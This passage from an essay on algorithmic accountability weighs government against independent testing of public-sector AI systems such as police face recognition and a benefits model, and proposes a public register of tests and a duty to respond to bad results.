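The temptation extends beyond foreign rivals to a government's own agencies, because the government has an interest in the reputation of its police and benefits office. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions judged the fairness of its own benefits model. The police database had an outside tester, but the Home Office commissioned the report and controlled when it came out.

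### Government testers or independent ones

Governments can compel access, hold secret test data and draw on intelligence about real attackers, which outsiders can rarely do. They can also pay for the same test every month for years, longer than a university grant would last. No academic group could easily have assembled the 18 million photographs in NIST's 2019 face recognition study.

Independent testers are freer than governments to choose embarrassing subjects. Academics reported bias in Microsoft's and IBM's face recognition systems before NIST published its large study of the problem. Journalists revealed that British police chiefs had reversed their own fix. The Home Office's summary of the test had not mentioned the reversal. University researchers, not a regulator, exposed the failures of Epic's sepsis alarm.

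Testers outside government can have conflicts of interest. A company that sells security tools benefits from alarming results, and an auditor paid by a developer may worry about losing the contract. Outside testers also rarely see internal records.

A test's independence depends on who chooses what to test, who runs the test, who decides when to publish and who can force a change. In the British case, the laboratory ran a rigorous test, but the Home Office commissioned it and decided when to publish, and a chief constable set the threshold. A more independent laboratory would have changed little unless someone outside the Home Office and the police had also controlled publication or the threshold.

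A mixed arrangement could keep the advantages of both. Government testers could run the tests that need secret data or special access, and a board independent of ministers could choose some of the systems and set the publication dates. Universities could repeat the less sensitive tests. The government could also keep a public register of every test it starts, listing the system, the date and the reason for withholding any results. The register would cost little and would let a legislature see that a report was overdue without revealing how to attack the systems.

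To make someone accountable for acting on the findings, the register's rules could require the organisation that uses a system to state, within a month of receiving a bad result, whether it will repair the system, restrict it or keep using it unchanged. If British police chiefs had been required to explain in October 2024 why they were lowering the threshold again, Parliament and the data regulator could have challenged the decision while it was still new.
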